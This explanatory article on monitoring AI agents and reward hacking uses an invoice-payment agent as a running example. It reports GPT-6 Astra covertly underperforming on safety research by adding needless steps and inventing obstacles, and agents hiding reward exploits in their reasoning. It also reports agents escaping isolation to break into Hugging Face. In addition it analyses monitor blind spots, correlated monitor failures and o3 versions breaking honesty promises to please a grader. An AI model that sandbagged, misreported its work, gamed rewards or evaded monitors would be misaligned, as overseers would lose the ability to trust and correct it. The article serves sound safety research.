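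Of 60 runs, 14 contained an attempt to cheat and 35 were honest failures. A small monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 13 of the 14 attempts with one prompt but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. A stronger monitor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught between 6 and 11 attempts, depending on the prompt and the evidence it received, and never flagged more than 3 honest failures. When Kezendirane added a ready-made list of what each action had changed, Gemini caught 6 attempts instead of 10 with one prompt and 9 instead of 11 with the other.

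A simple program with two rules caught all 14 attempts with one false alarm, and combining it with Gemini gave the same result. The rules apply the same definitions of cheating that Kezendirane used to label the runs, so catching all 14 is less impressive than it looks. Still, the result shows that people may not need an AI monitor when they know exactly what to look for.

Kezendirane then scripted runs with a kind of cheating that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. The agent added orders to its list and completed those, which lowered the share of orders left unfinished. The rules missed it, as expected. Gemini also missed it in all 5 of the first runs and all 25 of a second set, even with a prompt that defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. In its explanations, Gemini usually described the added orders correctly and then called the run an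 incomplete task.

Llama, the weaker monitor, flagged all 25 of the second set when it had the full log, and none of 25 similar-looking honest failures. But every alarm came with a wrong explanation, that the agent had removed orders from the list. An accountant who received such an alarm would check the log, find nothing removed, and quite possibly dismiss the alarm.

The experiment used one artificial task, weak agents and only 14 real attempts to cheat, and Gemini ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. A stronger monitor might well have recognised the unfamiliar trick. But a company can't assume that a monitor that performs well on known faults will also recognise unfamiliar ones.

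### Nine true alarms and a hundred false ones

In Kezendirane's main test, Gemini flagged 1 of 35 honest failures, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 15%. For a company that makes 10,000 payments a day, even a 1% rate causes difficulty, and a 15% rate is far worse.

Suppose the invoice agent makes ten wrong payments a day, and a monitor flags 90% of the wrong ones (its recall) and 1% of the good ones (its false alarm rate). It raises 9 true alarms. It also raises about 100 false ones, because 1% of 9,990 is 99.9. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 9 out of 109, or about 8%. In general, if a share π of outputs is bad, a monitor with recall *r* and false alarm rate *f* has

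precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

When π is very small, the false alarm rate affects precision far more than recall does. Perfect recall would raise precision from 8% to only 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

A monitor with low precision can still save money. At £1 a check, the company spends £109 a day to stop nine duplicates worth £4,500. But the checks take an accountant over three and a half hours, and 11 out of 12 alarms are false. Anyone doing this for months will be tempted to clear alarms without checking them properly. If they do, the real recall falls well below 90%.

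The same arithmetic makes benchmark results hard to interpret. Researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This monitor would have an F1 of 0.94 in a test where half the payments are bad, but only 0.15 on the company's real payments, with the same recall and false alarm rate.

The company can measure precision by counting what the accountants find. Recall is harder to measure, because the missed duplicate is one of 9,891 payments that raised no alarm. Reading a random 5% of those would take the accountants about 16 hours a day and uncover a missed duplicate once every 20 days.

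AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale. AI News reports that an OpenAI monitor reviewed tens of millions of records of its coding agents' work in about five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. Serious misbehaviour may have been extremely rare, or the monitor may have missed it, and we can't tell which from the number of alerts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said it could not yet measure with confidence how much the monitor missed in real use.

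### A cheap stage before a costly one

A company can reduce both the cost and the false alarms by using two monitors in sequence. Suppose a program checks every payment, at a tenth of a penny each. Its threshold is low, so it flags 95% of the wrong payments and 5% of the good ones. That leaves about 509 payments, of which nine or ten are wrong. An AI model then checks only these, at 10p each, and flags 95% of the wrong ones and 2% of the good ones. The accountants receive about 9 true alarms and 10 false ones.

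Recall is still 90%, but precision has risen from 8% to 47%. The two stages cost about £61 a day, whereas running the AI model on every payment would cost £1,000.

These figures assume that the AI model clears good payments equally well whether or not the cheap program flagged them. It may do worse on the flagged ones, because some good payments, such as two identical orders in one week, look odd to any monitor. With a 2% false alarm rate, the AI model would raise about 200 false alarms if it checked all 9,990 good payments. If the cheap program also flags all 200 of those payments, the AI model clears none of them, and precision is only about 4%. The first stage then saves computing costs but none of the accountants' time.

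The second stage also can't catch a bad output that the first stage passes. A duplicate that gets a very low score from the first-stage program is a confident miss, meaning a bad output that the monitor rates as so unlikely to be bad that nobody checks it again. Designers therefore usually accept many false alarms at the first stage. They can also send a random sample of the unflagged outputs to the second.

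### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI monitors its own agents in stages. It expanded this monitoring after some agents broke into Hugging Face, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes the new version. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation and read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

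OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, although this varies a good deal between workloads.

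OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, sets out four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises them:

- Probes read the model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. A random 5% of the activity they pass goes to the next layer anyway.
- An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
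- An investigative agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence.
- For sensitive work, a further layer compares the agent's record with evidence from elsewhere, such as network logs, before it alerts a person.

The most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) and the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer. High-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

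When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through the new system, it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real break-in. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to that incident. A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

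A monitor can raise alarms only about activity it covers. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the Hugging Face incident began in internal security tests that the misalignment monitors did not cover. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by the evaluation group METR, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the system's coverage as of July. By late October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all internal Codex traffic and most work by somewhat weaker models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitoring in mid-November covered most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments where models use tools.

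A small gap in monitoring can matter when faults are rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier version of the system left less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic unmonitored, mainly in custom or local set-ups. For the invoice agent, 0.1% of a day's traffic is ten payments, the same number it gets wrong each day.

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's monitoring for outside customers doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's own reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security staff. A company whose invoice agent ran on such a model would still need its own accountants to deal with the alarms.

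### What internal signals add

OpenAI's system uses more than outputs. Its probes read activations, and its reviewers read reasoning that a developer may not show to outsiders, so an auditor with only query access could not run it.

Such an auditor would mainly lose time. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested whether a monitor could detect reward hacking while a model was still writing. They fine-tuned three small open models on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. They trained the monitor on activations from models fine-tuned on only one kind of example, then also tested it on models fine-tuned on both.

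For each token and each of several network layers, the monitor estimates the probability that the model is reward hacking. It averages these estimates over the tokens, then over the layers, and flags the response if the result is at least 0.5. For models trained on any hacking examples, its F1 was between 0.76 and 0.96. The signal of hacking appeared early in the Llama model's reasoning and grew towards the end of the Qwen model's. A monitor could in principle use this signal to stop a response before anyone receives it.

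However, Wilhelm and colleagues scored their monitor against another model's verdicts on the finished answers. Their F1 figures therefore measure how well the activations agree with an output monitor, and are little evidence of whether activations reveal hacking that an output monitor would miss. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, also reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that can detect it in real time. It is less clear how well such probes detect new kinds of misbehaviour. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing this for its own probes, and therefore sends the random 5% to the next layer.

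### Why three monitors may be little better than one

A company without access to activations might instead run several output monitors and take a vote. If their errors were independent, this would work extremely well. Suppose three monitors each have 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and the company acts when at least two of them flag a payment. The vote misses a duplicate only if two or three monitors miss it:

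3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So recall rises from 90% to 97.2%. Replacing 0.1 with 0.01 and 0.9 with 0.99 in the same formula gives a false alarm rate of about 0.03%, or three false alarms a day instead of 100.

Now suppose the three monitors run on the same AI model and read the same invoice. On a random half of payments, they behave as a single monitor and give the same verdict, right or wrong. On the other half, they err independently. The chance that the vote misses a duplicate is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.028, or 6.4%, and the false alarm rate is about 0.51%.

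| Monitors | Duplicates caught, out of 10 | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Three, independent errors | 9.7 | 3 | 77% |
| Three, same verdict on half of payments | 9.4 | 51 | 15% |
| Three, same verdict on all payments | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |

Adding more monitors of the same kind would hardly help. A hundred of them would nearly eliminate the independent errors but leave the shared ones, so the company would still miss 5% of duplicates and get about 50 false alarms a day.

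Real monitors share errors. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) cites evidence that language models give the same wrong answers far more often than chance would predict, and measures how monitors fail together when they approve invoice payments. The main experiment used twelve small models from four families. Each model read one of three independent sources: the invoice, the company's own file on the supplier, or the supplier's portal.

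Zanolini tried to make the monitors approve frauds and block good payments. Whenever monitors could be reliably led to approve a fraud, the cause was a misleading source, and only the monitors that read that source were affected. Wrongful blocks depended more on the model and could happen to monitors on all three sources at once. Larger commercial models showed the same pattern for wrong approvals but were much harder to mislead into blocking good payments.

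This suggests counting sources instead of votes. Four monitors read each source, so one misleading record could produce four wrong approvals. To be safe from this, a company that gives every vote equal weight would have to require at least five approvals. If it counted sources instead, two approvals would be enough, as long as they came from monitors that read different records. A good payment could then go through even if many more monitors wrongly objected to it. On new data, the two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% and was no safer.

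The two-source rule failed Zanolini's worst-case test. In one case, every monitor that still approved a good payment read the same source, so no rule for combining the twelve verdicts could have approved the good payments and blocked the frauds. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the records fixed this in all the cases tested, because persuasive wording can't change the program's result. Zanolini recommends giving the monitors different inputs, requiring agreement from two sources, and including at least one monitor that persuasive wording can't affect.

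The sources must also be able to reveal the fault being checked for. The invoice and the supplier's portal may both list number 4417 as a genuine bill, and a company that relied on those two would pay for the paper twice. The warehouse's delivery record would show that only one load had arrived. Lu similarly points out that several different supervisors may all rely on the same incorrect information, so their agreement doesn't show that an action is safe.

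### What users notice

Users sometimes notice failures that a system's monitors were not set up to find. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, looked for unknown faults in ChatGPT by having AI judges search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then assess whether something ChatGPT did had caused it. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

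A user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. Without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user lost everything in the sheet. A monitor that read only the code would have had trouble finding fault with it, because the code matched one of the request's two possible meanings. In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before it admitted that it couldn't do the work.

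The judges also grouped the problems they found. Without being told what to expect, they found known differences between OpenAI's models, such as GPT-5's less friendly tone compared with GPT-4o. More capable judges were better at telling real problems from false alarms. However, the test set contained more bad behaviour than real traffic does, so the scores would not carry over directly.

A doubled risk is too weak a signal to trigger an alarm. If 1% of ordinary conversations contained a violation, about 2% of those with a worsening mood would, so about 98 out of 100 alarms would be false. A worsening mood is more useful for deciding which conversations a more expensive monitor should read.

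Monitoring users' reactions also works only if the person affected can tell that something is wrong. A supplier who receives £2,000 twice is unlikely to get upset. For the invoice agent, this monitoring would miss the same duplicates as the reward, which was based on complaints.

Expert users can notice problems that monitors don't flag. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of how its own researchers noticed Astra doing poor work on safety projects. Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, gave up on solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The company's monitors had not flagged this as misalignment. OpenAI then built a test with matched coding tasks, and Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities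 work. The researchers could spot the problem because they knew what competent work on those tasks looked like, as the accountants do with payments.

### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Once a monitor works, developers may be tempted to train against it. For example, the company could deduct points from the invoice agent for every payment the monitor flags. The agent could then score higher by paying fewer duplicates, or by paying only the kinds the monitor misses. Both would reduce the number of alarms and receive the same reward. If the monitor tends to miss duplicates with a slightly different total, training might produce an agent that pays mostly those.

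According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI observed agents that kept exploiting their rewards while hiding it in their reasoning. When a monitor flags something during training, OpenAI now leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data, so the model gains nothing by hiding the exploit. Sheahan's project likewise used the mood of users only to find conversations worth examining, and did not train models to improve it.

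Lu describes a stricter separation for tests of AI agents, called silent monitoring. The monitor collects records through a one-way channel and never questions the agent or changes the agent's inputs or rewards. It reports its findings only to the human evaluators and never stores them where the agent can read them. An agent may still work out that it is being watched, so Lu argues that the controls must work even if the agent changes its behaviour to avoid detection.

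Because of this separation, the monitor's findings don't directly correct the agent. If the monitor finds duplicates on Monday, the agent will propose more on Tuesday unless someone changes the reward or stops the agent. The separation is also hard to maintain completely. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks the monitors' flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue or change it. That is sensible, but engineers who keep adjusting the training until the flags go down are also selecting for a model that raises few flags. To find out whether the behaviour has improved, they need evidence that wasn't used in those decisions, such as a random sample of payments for the accountants to read.

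## How a wrong reward can look right

Engineers who train an AI system usually watch its average reward, and a rising average normally means training is working. But the invoice agent's average reward would rise in much the same way whether the agent was learning to pay suppliers promptly or to pay them twice.

### The gap between reward and true objective

An output *y* receives a reward R(*y*) and has a value T(*y*) under the true objective. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) calls the difference T(*y*) − R(*y*) the proxy gap. A gap is harmless if it is the same for every output, because a reward that overrates every output by five points still gives the best outputs the highest scores. A gap does harm when it makes the reward rank outputs in the wrong order, as the invoice reward does when it scores paying a duplicate invoice above holding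 it. The survey calls such a reward misspecified.

Some ranking errors don't matter, such as errors in ranking two outputs so bad that no trained system would produce either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) defines a reward as misspecified if the system that maximises it does worse on the true objective than the best possible system. The invoice reward is misspecified by this definition too, since an agent that holds duplicates is possible and would serve the company better.

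### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare whole systems by average reward and average true value. A reward is hackable if some possible system has a higher average reward than another but a lower average true value.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no set of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner.

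That changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing averages 0.5 in both reward and true value. A robot that always cleans the kitchen averages 0 in reward and 1 in true value, so the worse robot now has the higher reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If systems can vary their probabilities freely, as language models can, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all systems exactly as the true objective does or gives them all the same score. A simple version of the argument uses lotteries between the best system and the worst. Suppose a third system is worth as much as a lottery with a 70% chance of the best system but earns only as much reward as one with a 60% chance. A lottery with a 65% chance then earns more reward than the third system but is worth less. To rule this out, the two percentages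 must match for every system, which makes the rankings identical.

The result is less strict for a finite list of systems. Skalse and colleagues stated in their second theorem that such a list always allows an unhackable reward that differs from the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition. With two systems of different value, for example, any reward that tells them apart ranks them either correctly or in reverse.

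Almost every practical reward is hackable by this definition, so the definition can't separate dangerous rewards from tolerable ones. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings, and they advise validating a trained system before deploying it.

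*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from a reference system, such as the people or software already doing the job. It counts a reward as a reasonable stand-in for the true objective if the two are correlated across the reference system's behavior. It defines reward hacking as occurring when training on that reward produces a system that does worse on the true objective than the reference system did. A company can apply this test more easily, because it only has to ask whether it would have been better off keeping the reference system.

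But the test can also miss a fault. Suppose the company's clerks used to make 510 wrong payments a day, and the agent makes 400, all of them duplicates. This is not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even though the reward has taught the agent to waste money.

### Why agreement on ordinary outputs is not enough

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in a traffic simulator, where a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true objective was to shorten everyone's commute, and the reward was average speed. When the self-driving cars drove as people do, higher speeds went with shorter commutes, so speed looked like a good measure. After training on speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true score fell from −2,280 with human-like driving to −57,380. This problem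 didn't show up in the original data because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely.

The same thing can happen with payments. Suppose the clerks made 10,000 payments a day: 9,490 were right and drew no complaint, 500 were wrong and drew a complaint, and 10 were duplicates that nobody noticed. Each payment earns one point of reward if nobody complains, and one point of true value if it is right. The two scores differ only on the 10 duplicates, and their correlation is 0.99.

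The company then trains the agent on this reward. The agent learns to avoid every mistake that draws a complaint, but it also pays any second copy of an invoice it receives. Suppliers' billing systems start sending more copies, until the agent pays 600 of them a day. Its reward is now perfect, even though it makes 90 more wrong payments a day than the clerks did.

The company measured the correlation correctly for the clerks' mix of payments, in which unnoticed duplicates were too rare to affect it, but training changed that mix. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with reward models, which learn from examples how to score outputs. Strong optimisation moves a system towards outputs that were scarce in those examples, where the scores are least reliable.

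### How much a correlation can guarantee

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst that can happen to the true objective for a given correlation. Their bound uses three quantities:

- *r* is the correlation between the reward and the true objective on the reference system's outputs.
- *G* is the trained system's gain in average reward over the reference system, in standard deviations of the reward on the reference system's outputs.
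- χ² (chi-squared) is the distance between the two systems. For each kind of output, divide its frequency in the trained system by its frequency in the reference system. Average these ratios over the trained system's outputs and subtract 1. Two systems that behave identically are at distance 0.

The bound is then

true improvement ≥ *rG* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *G*²)

with the improvement in standard deviations of the true value, again on the reference system's outputs.

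The proof splits the true objective into two parts. One moves with the reward and has size *r*. The other is unrelated to the reward on the reference system's outputs and, by Pythagoras, has size √(1 − *r*²). The change in the system's behaviour splits in the same way, into a part of size *G* that raises the reward and a part of size √(χ² − *G*²) that does nothing for it. The two parts tied to the reward give a guaranteed gain of *rG* in the true objective. The relationship between the other two is unknown, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the loss from them is at most the product of their sizes, which occurs when they point in exactly opposite directions.

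The table gives the guaranteed change in true value for two correlations when the reward has risen by one standard deviation (*G* = 1):

| Distance χ² | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.46 | −0.20 |
| 5 | +0.03 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −0.41 | −1.80 |

The reward curve shows the same gain in all six cases. The bound guarantees an improvement only while χ² is below *G*²/(1 − *r*²), which is about 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9 and 1.6 for a correlation of 0.6. A negative figure is the furthest the true value could have fallen, and the actual result will usually be better.

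In the clerks example, the worst case happened. The correlation is 0.99 and *G* is only 0.23, but unnoticed duplicates are 60 times as common as before, which brings χ² to about 3.5. The bound is −0.041 standard deviations, or 90 extra wrong payments a day.

The bound applies only if the trained system never does anything that the reference system never did. Otherwise the possible loss is unlimited, because the correlation contains no information about new behaviour. The company also has to know *r*, which it can estimate only by measuring the true value of some outputs. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way yet to choose it. The distance is also hard to estimate. Liu and colleagues train a second network to tell the two systems' outputs apart, but its estimates may miss the rare events that matter most.

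The bound suggests a remedy, which is to penalise a system during training for moving away from the reference system. Laidlaw and colleagues did this, based on a similar bound of their own. In the traffic simulator, the penalty raised the true score to −1,150, about twice as good as human-like driving. However, they chose the penalty's strength by checking the true score. Liu and colleagues point out that this isn't possible when the true objective is unknown.

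### The hacking threshold

Developers can also optimise a system's outputs without further training. In best-of-*n* sampling, the system writes *n* candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation, but it also makes the chosen output more likely to be one whose reward is too high, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

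Suppose the invoice agent drafts *n* payment schedules each morning and carries out the one with the highest reward. A schedule's rank is its position by reward among all possible schedules, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Suppose a schedule's true value equals its rank, except that the top 5% are worth nothing because they get their high rewards by paying duplicates. Across all possible schedules, the correlation between rank and true value is 0.73. The chosen schedule's average rank is *n*/(*n* + 1), and its average true value is that figure times 0.95^(*n* + 1).

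| Schedules drafted (*n*) | Average reward (rank) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Someone watching only the reward would see the middle column, which rises quickly and then levels off, just as it would if optimisation were succeeding. Nothing unusual happens to the reward at *n* = 4, where the true value peaks, or at *n* = 14, where the true value falls below its starting level. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the peak the hacking threshold and counts any further optimisation as reward hacking. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, hacking begins only at *n* = 14.

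In their main theorem, Khalaf and colleagues prove that the average true value has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. It may only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem assumes that stronger optimisation always shifts probability from lower-scoring outputs to higher-scoring ones, in a precise sense that best-of-*n* satisfies.

The theorem also needs a condition that the paper leaves out. It allows the true value to depend on the reward in any way, as long as the true value is bounded and never negative. Suppose a schedule is worth 1 if its reward is in the top 1% or between the 50th and 80th percentiles, and 0 otherwise. The average true value then rises to 0.42 at *n* = 3, falls to 0.18 at *n* = 15 and climbs towards 1 after that, so it has two turning points. For best-of-*n*, the result holds if the true value changes direction at most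 once as the reward increases, as it does in the table. A company that can't confirm that this condition is met shouldn't assume that the first peak it finds is the only one.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues treated an established reward model's scores as the truth and trained much smaller models to imitate them. They then used the small models to choose among up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true score rose and then fell as the number of responses increased. Their method for finding the point where the true score starts to fall works well, but it needs a set of outputs with both the true score and the imitation's score, so someone has to measure the true value at least once.

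### When the written reasoning leaves out the reward

An overseer might hope to find the fault in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested this on three open models and three tasks. For each model and task, they trained one copy of the model with a correct reward and another with a wrong one. In the first task, the prompt set a word limit and the wrong reward went to responses that exceeded it. In the second, the model judged two equally good responses and the wrong reward favoured the one by Google's Gemini. In the third, the wrong reward went to code that passed some but not all of its tests.

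By the end of training, the copies with wrong rewards hacked them in 87% of cases on average, while the copies with correct rewards produced the same kind of output in 5%. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the task and the model's reasoning but not its final output, and flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the first task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. On the coding task, some models' reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Nobody had trained the models to hide anything. The prompts never mentioned the reward, and the models mostly reasoned about what was in the prompts.

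Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy that doesn't require developers to know what is wrong with the reward. They show another AI model some outputs from the first training run, with their rewards, and ask it to describe what the reward favours. They then restart the training with the description added to half of the prompts. The model being trained learns to mention the reward in its reasoning even without the description. With this training, the monitor flagged 85% of the hacks.

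The models still hacked their rewards in 79% of cases, so the remedy mainly makes the problem visible. It also caused false alarms on the judging task, where the correct reward was highest for an exact tie and the monitor flagged properly trained models that reasoned about producing a tie. The descriptions may be more useful than the monitoring. According to one, the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality", and a developer who read that would know what to fix.

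The wrong rewards in these experiments were unusually blatant, since they reinforced nearly the opposite of what the prompt asked for. But the monitor did no better on average when the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, so the contradiction doesn't seem to be the cause of its poor performance. The invoice agent's reasoning might carefully consider whether the supplier is genuine without showing a monitor that the agent earns a point for paying twice.

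### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn to aim at the reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions. Developers therefore can't tell from good training results which kind of model they have.

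To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If a model follows the grader, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task should break the promise more often.

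The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Before it read any invented documents, the late version broke its promise at a rate close to 87%. It could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

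Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. The researchers checked the method on other models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right authority.

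The results concern intermediate versions of one model, and the released o3 may behave differently. The documents could also have had side effects. In the early version, both sets reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. Still, the change over the run is large and in the direction one would expect if following the grader earns reward on many different tasks.

An auditor with only query access couldn't repeat this experiment, because it requires training the model further. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is a poor substitute, since a capable model may recognise the test and choose the answer it thinks the evaluator wants. The researchers also count monitors in deployment as graders, so a reward-seeking invoice agent might hold duplicates when it believed a monitor would catch them and pay them when it believed otherwise.

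### What an outside standard has to cover

The company can't calculate the correlation or find the hacking threshold from the reward alone. Both require a separate measurement of the true value, so for the invoice agent, accountants must judge payments without seeing the reward.

The accountants need to judge the agent's own payments. Unnoticed duplicates were so rare among the clerks' payments that the accountants would need to check about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one. After training, 6% of the agent's payments are duplicates, so checking 49 gives the same chance. The accountants can find faults even faster by starting with payments that earn full reward and belong to a type that has become much more common since training began.

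Their judgements can also be used to repair the reward. In a method proposed by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people say whether they prefer the behaviour of the trained system or that of a reference system, and the method uses their answers to learn a correction to the reward. The correction leaves the reward mostly unchanged where it already agrees with people's preferences, and elsewhere mainly lowers the reward for behaviour they reject. On a set of standard reward-hacking problems, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a new reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. The researchers generated the preferences by computer from the known true reward, so the method may work less well with real experts, who make mistakes and disagree.

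Correcting the reward once is seldom enough. After it stops giving credit for duplicate payments, further training may lead the agent to some other payment that the reward scores too highly, so the method repeats the comparison with new outputs after each round of training.

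## Comparing the reward with expert judgement

A validation study can expose a wrong reward only if the company collects the accountants' verdicts carefully. A random sample of payments will contain few duplicates, and accountants who see the reward's score on each payment may be inclined to approve the duplicates they do find.

### Choosing the payments

Suppose 200 of the agent's 10,000 daily payments resemble an earlier one in supplier and amount. The company wants to examine these closely, so it samples 100 of them and 100 of the 9,800 ordinary payments. The accountants find that 51 of the look-alikes and one of the ordinary payments are wrong.

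In this sample, 26% of payments are wrong, but the rate is that high only because the company oversampled payments likely to be wrong. To estimate the daily rate, it multiplies each group's error rate by the number of payments in that group. 51% of 200 is 102 and 1% of 9,800 is 98, so about 200 payments a day are wrong, or 2%. Nearly half of that estimate comes from a single wrong payment among the 100 ordinary payments sampled. The 95% confidence interval for the ordinary payments runs from about 2 wrong payments a day to about 530, so the company should sample many more of them before it relies on the total.

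The company should also include payments large enough that a single mistake would be costly, and the outputs with the highest reward, because training makes those more common. Nearly every payment earns one point, so the company can select this last group by ranking whole payment schedules by total reward and drawing payments from the top few. If each of the four groups has 100 payments and three accountants each spend two minutes on every payment, the study takes 40 hours of their time in total.

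### Collecting the verdicts

The company writes down what will count as wrong before anyone looks at individual rewards. Otherwise it may be tempted to adjust the definition once it sees how the reward is performing. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, fixed their cases, scoring criteria and grading procedure before they tested any medical AI systems.

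The company then removes the reward's score from each record, along with any sign of whether the agent or a clerk made the payment. An accountant who knows that a payment earned full reward may check it less thoroughly, and the company would then be validating the reward against a verdict the score had influenced. Each accountant receives the invoice, the ledger and the delivery record, and works alone, because one confident colleague could otherwise settle all three verdicts. The company can also plant some duplicates among the records. If the accountants find only 14 of 20, they are probably missing real ones too.

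Many evaluators then reduce the verdicts on each case to a single "gold" label, such as the majority's view. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what goes wrong with this when a case allows more than one reasonable rating. Suppose a supplier bills for a deposit and later for the full price, with the deposit still included. One accountant may call the second payment an error, and another may call it a normal payment that a credit note will correct. If three accountants split two to one over this invoice, that means something different from a unanimous verdict, because a reward that matches the minority view hasn't clearly failed. The company should therefore keep all three verdicts.

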